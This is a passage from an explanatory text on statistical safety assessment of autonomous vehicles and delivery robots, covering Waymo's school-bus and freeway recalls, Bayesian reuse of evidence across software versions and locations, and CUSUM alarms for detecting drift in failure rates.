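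Waymo's answer has a similar weakness, because a car is cited only if somebody catches it, and few school buses run in summer. The answer also describes Waymo's cars since March 2026, but the question is about the November 2025 fix, which was a different version. That fix could have been inadequate even if the current software stops for every school bus.

### What would have tested the fix

The right unit of exposure is an encounter with a stopped school bus. By the rule for tests without failures, 2,995 independent encounters without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the fixed software illegally passes fewer than 1 stopped bus in 1,000. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief put the fleet's encounters at thousands a week. At 2,000 a week, the test would take about a week and a half.

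However, a limit of 1 in 1,000 may be too lenient. If the fleet was already meeting 2,000 buses a week in autumn 2025, its 12 citations in seven weeks amount to about 1 in 1,200 encounters. The true violation rate was higher, because police did not cite every violation, but even software that illegally passed 1 bus in 1,200 would have an 8% chance of completing the test. Waymo would need a stricter limit to show a clear improvement. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 clean encounters, or about 15 school weeks.

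Finding the encounters is harder than counting them. If the tester searches the cars' logs for moments when the software recognised a stopped school bus, the search will miss every bus that the software failed to recognise. It might also miss the case of 12 January, in which the car accepted the answer that there was no active school bus. Starting from the buses would give a better list. The Austin district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News. If the buses also record when and where each stop arm opens, the tester can match those records with the taxis' positions to find every encounter, including those without a violation.

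For each encounter, the log should include:

- the software version, time and place;
- the state of the bus's lights and stop arm, and whether the law required the car to stop;
- what the car detected, and any question to a remote assistant with the answer;
- video from before the car reached the bus until after it left.

This resembles the log that Salako and Muhammad recommend for a safety monitor, which records the version, the operating conditions and enough sensor data for someone to judge the decision later. NHTSA requested much of this information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025). It asked for the software version at each incident and the total number of times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus. Those figures would give an overall violation rate, but a rate for each version would also require the software version at every encounter, including those without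 a violation.

Staged encounters are less informative about the rate. In December, Waymo collected data on the district's buses to help its cars recognise the signals, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). School Transportation News describes a four-hour session with seven buses, after which the violations continued. Such a session can test whether the cars recognise the lights, but hundreds of runs past seven buses in one place are equivalent to far fewer independent encounters. The runs may also leave out the traffic that caused the software to treat the car as being in the way.

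None of the violations in the recall report led to a collision, so the fleet's low crash rate could not have revealed the problem. Even if 100 violations had injured two children, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still have rounded to 82%.

### Closed freeway lanes and police hand signals

Waymo's freeway service also had a failure that came back after a fix. In June 2026 the company recalled 3,871 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo took its cars off freeways, began installing an update on 16 June and started returning to them on 25 June, according to its report to NHTSA.

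Rivers reports that taxis had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one, a taxi drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then withdrew from freeways nationwide. One of the two recalls at the end of November covers these incidents, which caused no collisions or injuries. The recall's remedy, for now, is to keep the taxis off freeways.

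That remedy changes the operating conditions but doesn't fix the fault. Evidence from city streets remains valid, since the taxis drive there as before. When freeway service returns, Waymo will need a new claim about how its taxis handle closed lanes, with the amount of testing measured by the number of closures they encounter. A thousand miles of open freeway would provide almost no evidence for that claim.

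The other November recall covers taxis that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Officers can direct traffic on any street, so Waymo can't avoid this problem by keeping its taxis off one type of road. According to Rivers, a software change had already fixed one of the two problems before Waymo filed the recall.

### What an old version's record is worth

Suppose version 4.2 of the D2's software has completed 1,730 crossings without a failure. As in the earlier example of conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor was 80% confident beforehand that this version fails at most once in 10,000 crossings. Given the failure-free record, the assessor can now be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 crossings. The maker then releases version 4.3.

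If the assessor discards the old record, the new version needs 2,995 clean crossings under the classical rule, and a company that updates its software every month may never finish a test. The assessor could instead assume that version 4.3 is certainly no worse than the old one, so that every old crossing counts in full and the new version needs no test. Waymo's August release shows the danger of that assumption.

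Zhao and colleagues offer a middle course, in which the assessor states a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The method again looks for the worst prior that fits the assessor's beliefs, but each point in this prior is a pair of failure rates, one for each version. After *m* clean crossings with the old version and *n* with the new one, the lowest possible confidence in the new version is

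C = G / (G + B + W)

G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(m + n)

B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(m + n)

W = (1 − φ)(1 − p₀)^m (1 − p)^n

Here θ is the assessor's prior confidence that the old version met the goal ε, *p* is the claimed limit, and p₀ is the lowest failure rate that the hardware allows. G is the case where both versions are good, B is the case where both are bad, and W is the case where the old version was almost perfect and the update ruined it.

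With θ = 0.8, φ = 0.95 and p₀ at one in a million, the worst case for 1,000 updates is that both versions are good in 750, both are bad in 200, and the update turns an almost perfect robot into a bad one in 50. The old version completes 1,730 clean crossings in about 631 of the first group, 35 of the second and 50 of the third. The new version is good in only 88% of these roughly 716 cases, so it needs clean crossings of its own to get back to 95%.

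| Confidence that version 4.3 is no worse (φ) | Clean crossings it needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 290 |
| 95% | 1,050 |
| 90% | 1,640 |
| 80% | 2,420 |

The last row is higher than the 1,730 crossings the old version needed because the assessor began with 80% confidence that version 4.2 met the goal, while the two beliefs together guarantee only 60% for version 4.3. If the assessor can justify 80% for the new version directly, from its own design and verification, testing it from scratch is better.

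Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. After 69 million miles without a death, a new version needs no further miles if it is certain to be no worse than the old one, 19 million more if confidence in that is 99%, and 170 million more if confidence is 80%.

A longer clean record for the old version helps only up to a point. At φ = 0.95, the new D2 needs about 780 clean crossings if the old version completed 4,000, but 1,360 if it completed 10,000. This is because a very long clean record is evidence that the old version was almost perfect, and the worst prior assumes that the update made the system worse in that case.

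The method depends on where φ comes from. A record of past updates has the same weakness as the record of similar robots discussed earlier. Even if 19 of the last 20 updates made nothing worse, the 95% lower confidence limit on the rate of such updates is only 78%. The nature of the change can be better evidence. New colours on the screen where customers order deliveries are unlikely to affect street crossings, whereas a change to how the robot predicts traffic could affect almost every crossing.

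Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have since extended this approach in two papers, which Salako and Muhammad summarise. One uses safe operation before a change to argue for safety after it, assuming the change is an improvement. The other adds the assessor's confidence that the system has no faults, which lets earlier operation strengthen a claim when there is little data from after the change.

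### Moving to another district

The formula also works for a move, with the two failure rates now being those at the old and new locations. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* applies conservative inference to changed surroundings as well. But a tester who has sorted crossings into classes, as in the section on track tests, can often say more precisely what stays the same. If the D2 moves to a Hill district, its failure probability within each class may stay the same while the mix of classes changes.

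| Class of crossing | Failure probability in the Harbour district | Share in the Hill district | Failures added per 1,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 1 in 10,000 | 48% | 0.05 |
| No lights, clear view | 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 0.22 |
| Car hidden behind a parked vehicle | 1 in 50 | 3% | 0.60 |
| Tram tracks | Unknown | 5% | Unknown |

The three familiar classes add up to 0.87 failures per 1,000, about twice the Harbour district's total. The maker can measure the shares before the launch by having people push carts along the planned delivery routes. The Harbour district has no trams, so the old record has no data on the last class. About 1,500 crossings of tram tracks without a failure would put an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the failure probability there. The class would then add at most 0.10 to the total, keeping it just below 1.

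This calculation treats the old failure probabilities as exact, and it leaves little room for error. If hidden cars turn up in 4% of crossings instead of 3%, the robot exceeds its limit even without trams. The crossings within a class can also differ after a move. For example, a crossing with a clear view on a steep street may need a longer braking distance than any in the Harbour district.

### An alarm for drift

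The failure rate can change even if nobody updates the software or moves the robots. Wheels wear down, and a new school can fill quiet streets with children. The sequential tests described earlier end with a decision about two policies, but a check for drift has to run for as long as the fleet operates. A standard tool for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection.

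Suppose the D2 has been failing once in 10,000 crossings and the fleet makes 5,000 crossings a day. It then has one failure every two days on average. At the claim's limit of 1 in 1,000, it would have five a day. Each evening, the tester updates a score that starts at zero:

new score = old score + today's failures − 2, or 0 if the result is negative

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 3. If the score starts at 0 and the fleet has 1, 4 and 3 failures on three successive days, the score is 0, then 2, then 3, and the alarm sounds on the third day. The daily allowance of 2 is roughly the number of failures that would be equally likely at the good rate and the bad one. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long period with few failures doesn't delay the alarm if failures later increase.

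| True failure rate | Failures per day | Average time until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (no change) | 0.5 | 12 years (a false alarm) |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 | 150 days |
| 3 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 26 days |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.5 | 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 1.6 days |

These averages assume that failures are independent and that the score is zero when the rate changes. The alarm detects a tenfold increase almost at once but takes five months to detect a doubling. If it sounded at a score of 2, it would detect a doubling in 43 days, but false alarms would come every 17 months on average instead of every 12 years. A company that runs 100 such scores for different districts and types of failure would get a false alarm about every 45 days, even if each score gives one only every 12 years on average.

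The allowance has to change with the number of crossings. If the fleet grows to 10,000 crossings a day and the tester still subtracts 2, the alarm will go off every 150 days even if the robots perform as well as before.

Keeping a separate score for each kind of failure is worth the extra false alarms. Suppose a new fault at tram tracks causes one failure every two days, doubling the fleet's total failure rate. The main score would take 150 days to detect the increase. If failures at tram tracks were previously almost unknown, an alarm set to sound at the third one in a month would sound after about six days.

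After an alarm, the delay that matters to the public lasts until somebody acts. The first known school-bus case was on 22 September 2025, according to NHTSA's recall report. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events. The company decided on 30 October to send out a fix, and finished installing it 56 days after the first case. The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused. The D2's maker could avoid that argument during an emergency by publishing in advance how it will respond to an alarm. For example, it could promise that the robots will cross only at traffic lights until a corrected version has passed its own test.
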